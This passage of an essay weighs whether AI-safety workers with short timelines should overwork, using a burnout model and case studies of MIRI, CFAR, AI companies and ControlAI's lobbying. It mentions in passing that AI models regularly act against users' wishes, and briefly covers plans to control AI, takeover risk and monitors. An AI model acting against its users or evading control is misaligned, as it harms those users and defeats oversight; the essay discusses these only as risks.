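Work that misses the deadline may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people could use even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to direct later AI systems, which could then finish it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. One reply added that AI agents will take up an agenda only if the people running the AI company, or the AIs those people defer to, think it worthwhile. A researcher who may not finish in time should therefore write her ideas down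 clearly and persuade others that they matter, tasks that people in a hurry tend to skip.

### Is labour scarcer now than later?

Barnes's statement supports the claim that labour is scarce now. She says METR and the safety teams inside AI companies feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough, read developers' claims about safety and carry out all the assessments companies and governments request. Someone who can do this work well now would be hard to replace. But Barnes also complains that everything is rushed. AI companies have trained models on material they meant to avoid, and models regularly act against what users want. She thinks any "reasonable" civilisation would go much more slowly, so her evidence also supports slowing AI down.

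Suppose the field's total achievement grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The value of one extra person's work is then inversely proportional to the size of the field. An hour of work loses a fifth of its value each year if the field grows by 25% a year, and half if the field doubles every year. People who expect rapid growth should therefore do a lot now, unless they expect to improve just as quickly themselves.

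AI might speed this up. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the claim that most important safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI does much of the research, and that most present work is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this may lack ideas, but grants that the reasoning has some logic. Whether present work is marginal depends on how human and AI work combine. If people produce 10 units and AI later adds 1,000, doubling the human work raises the total by about 1%. If AI instead multiplies the value of what people have prepared by a hundred, doubling the human work doubles the total. In that case present work would be very valuable, but only if it prepares for what comes later.

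### Which work can't wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), identified five effects that make work more valuable early or late. One of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because people see a problem less clearly when it is far off and may work on the wrong part of it. Four others favour starting early:

- Course setting is easier before people have committed money and careers to a direction.
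- Self-improvement pays off for longer if people do it sooner.
- Growth compounds, since recruits can recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. If a research programme needs six steps of eight months each, it takes four years however many people join.

Ord expected work on existential risk to take decades, and recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth in the ten years to 2024. Someone who now expects to have only two more years for this work has less reason to recruit students or take a second degree. Some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so she has reason to start long projects today or drop those that can't finish in time. This is a weaker reason to work 60 hours a week, since longer hours may not make an experiment run faster or a regulator reply sooner.

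Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI timelines, takes a similar view. She told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the leading AI companies all plan to use AI increasingly in their safety work. She thinks that until crunch time, people should concentrate on whatever takes a long time to set up.

Holden Karnofsky (2021) ended a series of essays on the importance of this century with *Call to vigilance*, in which he did not tell readers exactly what to do because too many actions might be harmful. He asked them to take robustly good actions now and otherwise put themselves "in a better position to take important actions when the time comes". A defender of emergency mode can agree with this and say that the time has come. But someone who had decided that in 2021 and burned out by 2023 would have missed the past year, when the field's shortage of people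 was worst.

### The case for burning out

The most direct defence of sacrifice came from Buck Shlegeris, in the comments on Salamon's 2022 post about emergencies. He said, though very unconfident, that a high level of burnout might be right. He thought some people were good enough to hire if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such a person might do the most good in expectation by trying 60 hours, even if she then burned out and permanently gave up on alignment. He thought this especially plausible if labour loses value quickly because many more people will want to join later.

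His argument works best for people close to the hiring threshold. Someone who can't get a useful job working 35 hours a week, and has nothing else to contribute, loses little by burning out, while a researcher who is valuable at 35 hours loses much more.

Salamon doubted that labour was losing value so fast. She thought the field was growing, but not extremely fast, and that a newcomer who kept thinking clearly could expect to be more productive in two years. Under the logarithmic rule above, if the field grew 25% a year, the newcomer would have to become 56% more productive in two years to keep her marginal contribution constant. That seems possible for someone new to research. If the field doubled every year, she would have to become four times as productive, which seems unlikely. Shlegeris's argument is therefore stronger when the field grows faster. Salamon added that organisations will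 want veterans who already know how things work.

She had made the same mistake. In 2009 she thought she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, so she decided it was all right to cut corners. Thirteen years later she still thought she was a non-negligible part of it.

Her second reply was that existing projects were limited partly by a shortage of managers. Someone just good enough to be hired therefore contributes only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, or between having them and giving a busy manager one fewer person to supervise. If they would produce ten units of work and the next candidate nine, exhausting themselves to get the job adds one unit. They might have added more elsewhere while staying alert and curious.

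Salamon expected people on 60-hour weeks to notice less. She also worried that people who work such weeks for long periods have often unconsciously given up on important personal goals, which makes it hard for them to care sincerely about anything. She didn't mind people trying 60 hours for a while, especially if the challenge appealed to them, but she objected to people telling themselves that they won't matter after two years and might as well work themselves to exhaustion.

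Finally, she disliked talking about people as labour in a situation that nobody understands well. Battlefield medics can say whom to treat first, and she thought this reasoning was probably good for them because everyone can see what it achieves. She expected that in AI safety, talk of who is worth more would make people afraid and less willing to share their real views. But she thanked Shlegeris for saying what he thought. He agreed with "a bunch of this" and said he might explain later where they differed.

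Two other commenters made narrower points. Nisan thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether you burn out, and suggested trying many jobs on many teams to find one you could do for 60 hours. That would keep much of what Shlegeris wanted, with less risk of burnout. Sébastien Larivée doubted that the quality of people's insights depended much on their hours, and cited June Huh, a mathematician known for his short working days. His point applies mostly to people whose job is to have insights, and METR also needs people to run tests.

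The past four years favour Salamon's side of the exchange, since superhuman AI didn't arrive within two years and the field still needed experienced people in 2026. However, both arguments depend on dates and growth rates, so hers may no longer hold, even though it was right in 2022.

### Hours and judgement

A common argument against sprinting is that good judgement multiplies what people achieve, while extra hours only add to it. Suppose choosing the right problem makes someone's work three times as valuable, and choosing the right approach multiplies that value by four. If a researcher gets both right but works only 60% of the hours she could, she achieves 60% of her maximum. A colleague who works every possible hour but gets both wrong achieves about 8% of that maximum.

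Hours multiply output too, since someone who works no hours achieves nothing, but their effect has a narrower range. Going from 35 hours to 60 can multiply output by at most about 1.7, and will probably do less because of tiredness. The choice of problem could easily matter ten times as much. So if people have to choose between judgement and longer hours, they should be very reluctant to give up judgement.

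A researcher who works long hours may learn faster, get more feedback and meet the people who tell her which problems matter. Working shorter hours won't give good judgement to someone who lacks it. The argument against overwork is decisive only if overwork leads people to make worse choices, and the following model depends most on how much worse those choices are.

### A model of the sprint

The numbers in this model are illustrative. One researcher works steadily and produces one unit of useful work a year. Another sprints and produces 1.4 units a year for 18 months, then burns out and produces 0.5 a year from then on. The window closes at a constant hazard rate *h*, which is the chance per unit of time that it closes if it is still open. The chance that it is still open after *t* years is therefore e^(−*ht*). Work done after it closes counts for nothing.

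The steady researcher can expect to produce 1/*h* units before the window closes. The sprinter could expect to produce 1.4/*h* if he kept up his pace, but after 18 months his output drops by 0.9 units a year, to 0.5. The chance that the window lasts that long is e^(−1.5*h*), so he can expect to produce (1.4 − 0.9e^(−1.5*h*))/*h* units.

Now suppose that people who sprint are more likely to work on the wrong problem, and that work on the wrong problem is worthless. Let *q* be the sprinter's chance of working on the right problem, divided by the steady researcher's chance. The sprint wins if

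*q*(1.4 − 0.9e^(−1.5*h*)) > 1.

| Sprinter's relative chance of working on the right problem (*q*) | Hazard rate needed | Chance that the window closes within a year | Median deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 a year | 42% | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 0.76 a year | 53% | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 a year | 70% | 7 months |
| Below 0.71 | Sprint never wins | – | – |

If sprinting doesn't affect his judgement, the sprint is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that the window will close within about 15 months. If sprinting makes him 20% less likely to pick the right problem, that limit falls to about 7 months. If it makes him more than 29% less likely, he produces less than the steady researcher even while he is sprinting, because 1.4 × 0.71 is about 1.

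These thresholds are close to some forecasters' estimates. If the window closed when AI could automate all white-collar work, Lifland and colleagues' 35 to 65% chance of that happening before 2028 would imply a hazard rate of about 0.37 to 0.91 a year. If sprinting leaves their judgement intact, someone at the upper end should sprint and someone at the lower end shouldn't. At *q* = 0.8, neither should. So even people who accept some of the shortest published forecasts need to know how overwork affects their judgement before concluding that they should sprint.

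### What postponing the deadline does

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.8 a year, which gives a median deadline of about 10 months, and that sprinting doesn't affect judgement. A slowdown could then guarantee that the window stays open for one or two years, after which the hazard rate goes back to 0.8. The expected output is:

| Plan | No slowdown | One safe year | Two safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work steadily throughout | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
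| Sprint immediately | 1.41 | 2.40 | 2.98 |
| Work steadily, then sprint when the safe period ends | 1.41 | 2.41 | 3.41 |

With no slowdown, sprinting comes out ahead by 0.16 units. With two safe years, someone who sprints immediately does worse than someone who never sprints, and the best plan is to wait and sprint when the safe period ends. This is awkward for people who sprint to win a slowdown, because if they succeed, they will be exhausted for most of the time they gained.

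A slowdown is also worth far more than any sprint. Two extra safe years let each steady researcher do two more units of work, or 2,000 units across a field of a thousand equally productive people. Someone who raised the chance of a two-year slowdown by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would therefore achieve as much as the sprinter gains. This assumes that everyone uses the extra time well and that the slowdown has no downsides. Even so, people with short timelines have a strong reason to ask whether they could help postpone the deadline before asking how hard they can sprint.

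### Where the model could be wrong

Assuming that the sprinter never recovers weakens his case more than any other assumption. Suppose instead that he produces 0.5 units in the year after the sprint and then returns to normal. He gains 0.6 units during the sprint and loses 0.5 afterwards, so if his judgement is unimpaired, the sprint wins at any hazard rate. If he needs two years to recover, it wins when the median deadline is less than about 28 months. Some people recover from burnout within months. Others leave the field for good, which Shlegeris was willing to accept.

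A constant hazard rate also counts against the sprint, because it always leaves some chance that the window will stay open for many years, during which the burned-out researcher does badly. If he knew exactly when the window would close, he should sprint for any deadline less than 2.7 years away at *q* = 1, and less than 1.8 years away at *q* = 0.8. The case for sprinting is therefore stronger than the first table suggests for people who are confident that the window will close in 2027, but not for people who only fear that it will.

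People have wrongly expected catastrophe before. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't contribute to their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this perhaps wasn't so crazy, given how close the world came to nuclear war. But the war didn't happen, and they would have needed the money.

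He also advised readers to stay sane, healthy and financially intact in case someone later offered them leverage. He argued that the consequences of living as if there were no tomorrow would catch up with people even on the most extreme timelines he had seen, which at the time gave a high probability of doom within the decade. If a takeover came as soon as Christiano thinks possible, many of those consequences would not have time to catch up with people.

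Other assumptions favour the sprinter. The model treats work on the wrong problem as worthless, when it could do harm. It counts every hour before the deadline equally, but the final months may be worth much more if AI systems by then multiply what people do, and someone who burns out early would miss them. It also assumes the sprinter produces 40% more for 18 months, which is optimistic for anyone whose work depends on ideas. Employees with routine tasks and a good manager might come closer.

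### Should people plan for the short case?

Someone might accept that advanced AI is probably ten years away and still plan for two, because their work would matter more if it came that soon. Governments and companies would have done little to prepare, so each competent person would make more difference. The risk of an AI takeover would probably also be higher, which leaves more risk to reduce. Some people add that they can plan for the short timeline first and turn to the longer one if AI hasn't arrived by then.

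*Enough about AI timelines*, from April 2025, recommends avoiding the question of timelines by choosing work that helps on any of them. It suggests campaigning for a pause, because the case for one doesn't depend on the exact capabilities of the latest model. It argues that people who change strategy each time a company releases a model should already have expected more powerful ones. A reply agrees that people rely too much on a single median year, but recommends planning around the whole range of possible dates. The two positions are close, because work that helps on every timeline may still help much more on some than on others, so people need some view of the probabilities.

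Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts the points about neglect and risk but adds others. With more time, people who worry about AI can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world goes well afterwards. In a 2027 world, very fast progress makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power. In a 2045 world, China is more likely to lead, which would probably be worse for the future, according to the note. It places the 2035 world between these two dangers.

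Two contributors separately estimated how valuable the future would be in each world if humanity avoided a takeover, on a scale where 1 means a near-best future is certain. One estimated 0.21 for the 2027 world and 0.27 for the 2035 world, and the other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. By the first contributor's estimates, someone should focus on the 2027 world only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 world. By the second's, they would need to reduce it by at least 54% more.

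The contributors disagree about the value of the future by a factor of four or five, so their agreement about 2035 could easily be luck. Forethought admits that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed the ranking. Forethought's more useful point is that leverage has to be weighted by probability. For example, a researcher might give 2027 a 25% chance and 2035 a 40% chance, and think she could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points if it's 2027 and one if it's 2035. On the first contributor's estimates, her work is worth 0.25 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.105 for 2027 and 0.40 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.108 for 2035. So she has no clear reason to concentrate on 2027, even though she could reduce the risk twice as much in that case.

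The note gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the threshold for 2027, because in that world skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well within a year or so. People who work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, should plan for still longer timelines. The note also warns that some work for longer timelines, such as building a safety community in China, takes years and can't wait until the short ones have passed.

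People who plan for the short case still need a separate argument for sprinting. Suppose the window is equally likely to close in exactly 18 months or exactly nine years. The model's sprinter, who never recovers but keeps his judgement, gains 0.6 units over the steady researcher in the short case and loses 3.15 in the long case. Sprinting is justified only if a unit of work is worth more than five times as much in the short case as in the long one. A researcher could believe that, but differences of 29% or 54% are far too small. If she thinks 2027 matters twice as much as 2035, she has good reason to choose Hobbhahn's monitors over a ten-year theory, and to build them at a pace she can keep up.

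## Strategic mistakes blamed on urgency

People worried about AI have made several decisions that some of those involved now see as mistakes, and critics often blame urgency for them. Those arguing about whether to hurry now can use these decisions as evidence.

It is easy to make that accusation and hard to support it. To blame urgency for a decision, a critic has to show that:

1. The people who made the decision felt rushed.
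2. The rush made them leave out a step they would otherwise have taken, such as asking an outsider for criticism.
3. That step would have changed their choice.

Suppose a director who is short of time hires someone without checking his references, and he turns out to be hopeless. If his former employers would have praised him, the check wouldn't have helped. If she skips reference checks even in quiet years, the problem is her habits rather than urgency. When blaming urgency depends on three such conditions, a critic who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 34% confident that urgency caused the mistake.

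Bad decisions also have causes other than urgency. People can think slowly and carefully and still reach a false conclusion, or they may be motivated by money, status or rivalry. Escalating commitment and threat-rigidity can lead people astray even when they have plenty of time. A reasonable gamble can look foolish once it has failed, and participants who write about it years later may be biased because they have fallen out with their old colleagues.

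### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the broadest accusation, that people who warned about superintelligent AI convinced entrepreneurs that it was achievable and enormously powerful, and that some of those entrepreneurs then built AI companies. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and a few months later they helped found OpenAI. Valentine, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, thinks the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had a "key role" in inspiring Musk.

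Both are second-hand accounts of what the founders were thinking. A May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Musk, which became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman was clearly in a hurry, but only to beat a competitor. Competitors feel that pressure even if the goal is decades away, and OpenAI's launch announcement that December said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. A critic's strongest evidence would be the lack of a serious discussion of whether another company would make the race more dangerous. Altman dismissed the idea of stopping AI in a sentence, but the seven months between his email and the announcement were long enough for that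 discussion. Musk has said he wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought its co-founder Larry Page didn't take the danger seriously. Rivalry and a belief that AI was inevitable explain the decision well enough without a shortage of time.

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it, said in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that it was founded partly because AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within the coming decade. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public, so concern about safety slowed the company down at least once. Landau-Taylor notes that the founders cited ideas about alignment when they left, and that the company soon received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but he doesn't identify a step they skipped.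 If starting the company was a mistake, the founders may still have made it after long thought, having concluded that the world needed a more careful competitor.

His best evidence concerns the people giving the warnings. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, why they expected their awareness campaign to help when it could inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm, or seemed especially interested in the question.

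If he remembers this accurately, they left out an important step, and taking it might well have changed what they did. He raised the problem at the time, and says many others did too, so his criticism isn't hindsight. But he doesn't report that either of them felt too rushed to think about it, and people also avoid questions because the answers might be unwelcome.

Elsewhere in the essay, Landau-Taylor describes a movement whose urgency is "widely assumed but never justified" and whose members are united mostly by a feeling that something must be done. Yet he also says that its sharpest thinkers aren't strongly committed to short timelines, but think a takeover is fairly likely to come soon and consider that reason enough for extreme action. That weakens his case that urgency explains the leaders' choices, though urgency may explain why so many followers supported them. A reader in the LessWrong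 discussion of the essay pointed out that Landau-Taylor had been part of the wider rationalist community for some time. He therefore knows the people he is criticising, which makes his account more informative and perhaps less detached.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also rejects the usual remedy of buying time. It argues that delay helps only if society will handle AI better later, and that American institutions are getting worse. It would prefer that people spend their careers improving government, universities and companies, which would help whenever AI arrived. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy replied that slower development gives people more warning signs to learn from before anything kills everyone. This seems right for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which taught people things they could not have learned by running government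 better. But somebody has to act on the warnings, so institutions still matter.

The same commenter blamed much of the trouble on incompetent leaders, citing the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed him with almost no notice to employees or investors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later explained that the board had kept the plan secret because it expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it.

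This episode comes closest to meeting the standard. The directors skipped consultation because they felt they had to act before Altman could respond. Consulting people might have shown them that the staff would revolt, and they might then have prepared a fuller explanation or waited. But telling more people could also have let Altman defeat the plan earlier, so it isn't certain that they would have done better. In any case, they hurried because of Altman, and directors of a company unrelated to AI might have done the same.

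### CFAR's turn to AI risk

CFAR was tied to AI risk from the start. Valentine recalls in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that Yudkowsky's institute spent so much effort on summer programmes and training camps that it was doing little research, and that some large donors were annoyed. CFAR took over the training so that the institute could do research. Many people in the community also hoped that better habits of thought might produce extraordinarily capable and sane people, who would then improve science, politics and everything else.

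In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety and other risks to humanity's survival. She believed that poor collective thinking was holding the field back more than a shortage of people who endorsed AI safety, an argument that sounds almost like a warning against haste. CFAR would therefore try to help the relatively few people working on these risks to think better, alone and together.

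Salamon probably felt short of time when she wrote the announcement, since around then she decided against having a child partly because she thought timelines were short. CFAR's later actions also look more hurried than the announcement. In 2021 Salamon agreed that for a few years CFAR had been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. An organisation in a hurry might well drift from teaching people to think towards recruiting them. It can count recruits this year, while better thinking may take a decade to show results.

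A simpler explanation is that the training had disappointed people. Valentine says CFAR ran great workshops but turned no one into Ender Wiggin, the child military genius of a science fiction novel. He concluded that CFAR knew how to gather impressive people but not how to create them. Landau-Taylor likewise says the training programmes failed to deliver the promised upgrades and that the movement had given up on them by about 2017, which he thinks was a rational response to the evidence. If they're right, CFAR turned to AI risk partly because its original plan wasn't working.

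Salamon's later accounts give more support to the critics of urgency. In the discussion of her 2022 post on emergencies, she said she had sometimes heard people defend leaving others in poor working conditions, rather than spending managers' time improving them, because AI risk was an emergency. This is a direct report of people using urgency to justify skipping a step, but she didn't connect it to any particular strategic choice. By December 2025 she was running CFAR under the rule against large sacrifices without a feedback loop. The rule might have stopped some hurried mistakes at CFAR, but it would also catch a bad project chosen without hurry.

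Her testimony makes it likely that she felt rushed in 2016, and quite plausible that CFAR gave up some slow work as a result. Nobody can show that the slow work would have succeeded. CFAR had already been doing it for four years, with results that Valentine found disappointing, and four more years might have produced a breakthrough or just more good workshops.

### Pressure and secrecy at MIRI

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, after reading Zoe Curzi's account of harmful experiences at Leverage Research, another group with links to the rationalists. Taylor wrote that fear had largely kept her from saying much in public about her experience.

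She recalled Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. She also said she had been discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because a real conversation about timelines might make AI arrive sooner.

That second memory is relevant to the quality of MIRI's decisions. People decide how much to hurry based on their beliefs about timelines. If they can't discuss those beliefs openly, they are less likely to discover a mistaken one and may keep hurrying for years because of it.

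Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. Others were less convinced by her comparisons with Leverage. One former CFAR employee strongly denied that people there had cut themselves off and looked down on outsiders, and said their friendships outside the community had grown during those years. Another commenter thought MIRI's story about itself had been more urgent than Leverage's because of AI timelines, but didn't feel close enough to either group to be confident.

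Much of the discussion turned to Taylor's mental health. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that another person's influence had caused her problems, and she answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*. Her first post's score fell from above 200 before his comment to 61 by the time of her reply, when his comment stood at 382. The votes show that many readers came to trust her account less. Even if Alexander was right about her health, MIRI could still have discouraged open discussion of timelines, and that secrecy could still have led to bad strategy.

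After she left, MIRI formalised its secrecy in a policy of not disclosing research by default, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates to near the end of 2018. MIRI worried that its ideas could help others build dangerous AI. Two years later it announced that the research it had been pursuing since 2017 had largely failed.

In this case, a critic can point to a missing step, outside review, which could have exposed the flaws earlier and might have led MIRI to change direction before 2020. But MIRI skipped that step because it feared helping the wrong people, and an institute that expected AI in 2080 would have had a similar reason to hide ideas it thought were dangerous. Two or three years is also a fairly normal time to find out that a research programme doesn't work. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, few outsiders can judge whether their criticism would have made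 any difference, and there is too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

Skipping papers is a more ordinary practice that fits the critics' theory better, because researchers who feel rushed drop a step. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write papers puts off safety researchers whose timelines are shrinking. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, imagines someone who expects AGI within two years thinking, "We can't be standing around writing." Some researchers would avoid journals anyway, since traditional peer review is slow and a rival may publish first. To meet the full standard, a critic would need to find a project that went wrong because of a mistake that careful writing or peer review would have caught. That should be possible, because researchers could compare agendas written up thoroughly with those discussed only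 in blog posts and chat messages.

### Where does the urgency come from?

Taylor had already offered a different account of the field's hurry in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", part of which Milan_Griffes (2019) reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She described a fear that other groups, such as DeepMind or China, will develop AGI soon and won't make it safe. People who believe this conclude that their own side has to build it first and that they must discuss strategy in private, so that others don't get the wrong ideas. She thought these claims generally had little evidence and rested on "scary stories".

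If she was right, critics who blame urgency have overlooked one of its causes. People may adopt short timelines partly because short timelines justify giving them money and letting them work in secret. Giving everyone more slack wouldn't remove that incentive.

One commenter objected to the word "scam", which suggests lying, when Taylor seemed to mean honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses are probably too optimistic about how soon AI will arrive, but said this didn't make the opposite view true. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of the people she criticised were professors.

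His last point is weaker than it looks, because nonprofits also raise money and donors give more readily to urgent problems. Her scepticism has held up less well, since AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. People in 2019 may still have lacked good reasons for their short timelines, and some may have been both biased and roughly right. Her objection to private discussion doesn't depend on when AI arrives, and a community that is confident in its forecasts has less reason to avoid defending them in public.

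### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?*, published in three parts in April 2026, describes the plan for avoiding catastrophe as people around its author understood it in mid-2024. They would buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to pause if their models became dangerous. They would then develop AI that could do useful research, control it well enough to use it safely, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. One commenter thought this was the plan of one part of the field, associated with the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, and said others had been trying to keep different plans going.

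The plan assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment themselves and would need AI's help. Yet the last step got the least effort, and many hoped they could "wing it". It looks like the kind of step that people in a hurry skip because it has no immediate deadline, even though it matters enormously.

But they had other reasons for neglecting it. In 2024 nobody knew what research AI would be good at, which made it hard to plan how to use it. Improvising has also worked better than some people feared. The third part of *Have we already lost?* says that the rough methods people use to align and control AI have kept working at higher levels of capability than some expected, and gives this as one reason to think the field hasn't lost. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after that was written, makes this look less secure. So critics can reasonably argue that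 people skipped a step because they were rushing, but it's too early to say what that step would have changed.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains what went wrong without citing haste as a cause. Its author helped write the original proposal for companies to promise pauses, and now thinks voluntary promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Most companies adopted weaker versions, and even Anthropic, the first to make such a promise, has loosened its own. The American government turned against AI safety. Ambitious research programmes haven't had major successes. Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, which leaves everyone more exposed if Anthropic is wrong about something important.

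The author blames some of the failed governance plans on their own naivety in 2024, specifically the mistaken belief that companies would keep expensive promises while competing with each other. More time to think might have corrected this belief, since economists have studied such promises for decades. But the planners thought a binding halt was politically infeasible, so they might have tried voluntary promises even after careful thought.

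Concentrating people at Anthropic is also hard to blame on urgency alone. Someone with short timelines has a good reason to work where the most advanced models are, since many worrying behaviours don't appear in small ones. But Anthropic also offers interesting work, high status and a lot of money. Separating these motives would require asking people who joined what they would have done if they had expected AI in 2045, and they might not know.

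### The charge of too little alarm

Some people think the field's biggest mistake was to sound too calm. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) says the field avoided telling the public and politicians plainly that AI might kill everyone. He designed the Direct Institutional Plan for ControlAI, a campaign group that tries to inform everyone involved in democratic decisions about superintelligence and asks them to take a public position.

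Alfour divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. He thinks most AI policy organisations behave as if persuasion were the hard part, and therefore worry about looking respectable. In his experience it's the easiest part, because politicians don't want to die either, and most of those he meets have never heard of the risk. Before ControlAI's campaign began, many experts told the organisation that politicians couldn't be talked to about extinction, and some recommended focusing on current issues. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign.

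The "spectre" is his name for whatever keeps producing clever alternatives to honest warnings. He attributes it to fear, a taste for overcomplicated plans, enthusiasm for building AGI and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. As a result, he says, the field warned the public and elites about extinction risk ten years too late.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from mid-2026, makes the related argument that good safety practices already exist but nobody applies or enforces them, because most people who shape AI policy don't believe there is a problem. On this view, more research adds little until more people are alarmed.

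Alfour's accusation deserves the same test as the others. He would have to show that people held back out of fear or self-interest, that they would otherwise have given a clear warning, and that the warning would have made a difference.

He has first-hand evidence of holding back, since experts advised ControlAI against talking about extinction. Their advice doesn't show whether they were timid or had honestly misjudged what politicians would tolerate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that deliberately excluded the public for years, preferring private conversations with researchers, executives and policymakers. A deliberate choice looks worse than a simple mistake, but an organisation can prefer private meetings because it thinks they work. Others deny that there was much silence. One contributor to *And if it just accelerates the doom, weren't we still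 doomed?* notes that the arguments were on the public internet, that Yudkowsky discussed them on Sam Harris's podcast, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book, appeared on Joe Rogan's show and talked to the British government.

The same contributor doubts that communicating the risk did much good, and is fairly pessimistic about future efforts unless people target them carefully. Alfour thinks the community warned too few people, while Landau-Taylor thinks its warnings helped create the companies it fears. Both could be right, because the early warnings reached different audiences unevenly. Technology investors and AI researchers, who could build superintelligence, heard that it was possible, while most legislators, who could have restricted it, heard nothing. Landau-Taylor would object that legislators will also want to build it. He expects the American government to develop it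 for the military, as it has other powerful technologies.

Whether plain warnings work better now depends on how much support the signatures of 112 politicians show. One commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. The rest sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the signatories and found only one talking about the dangers of superintelligence. A recent parliamentary motion about chatbots had attracted 33 MPs, so perhaps a few dozen will sign most statements critical of AI. Alfour pointed to two debates in the Lords in January, but the commenter replied that the Lords debates five to ten subjects every working day.

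Another reader distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops people making a lot of money. Attention might be enough to get the first, but the second requires politicians to accept the whole argument. Signatories of the campaign's statement agree that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and call for binding regulation in Britain, but the statement doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) says the campaign was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition first, and that later conversations turned to prohibiting superintelligence. Some lawmakers now openly support a prohibition.

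The most detailed defence is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). It counts 125 signatories by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. About three full-time staff did most of the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Nearly half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. In March, 11 MPs from three parties also backed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. The post discloses a conflict of interest, since its two writers belong to a group founded partly by ControlAI staff.

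A comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain found it among the fastest, but the ranking depends on which signatories are counted. The Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years, also roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, got 87 MPs in a year, though it had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. ControlAI still did well for a small team with an unfamiliar subject, and it has shown that the experts were wrong about whether politicians would listen. It hasn't yet got a law passed, and its results don't show what would have happened if somebody had briefed Parliament in 2016.

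Urgency may even have contributed to the long silence. Someone who thinks there are five years left will find it quicker to talk to a few executives than to spend a decade educating legislators. If enough people make that calculation in 2015, and again in 2020, the decade passes without anyone doing the slow work. Salamon made the same kind of mistake in 2009, when she thought she needed to work hard for only five or ten years. But nobody in these accounts says they passed over legislators for lack of time, and critics who want to use this argument would first have to find someone who passed them over for that reason.

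## Lessons from climate emergency rhetoric

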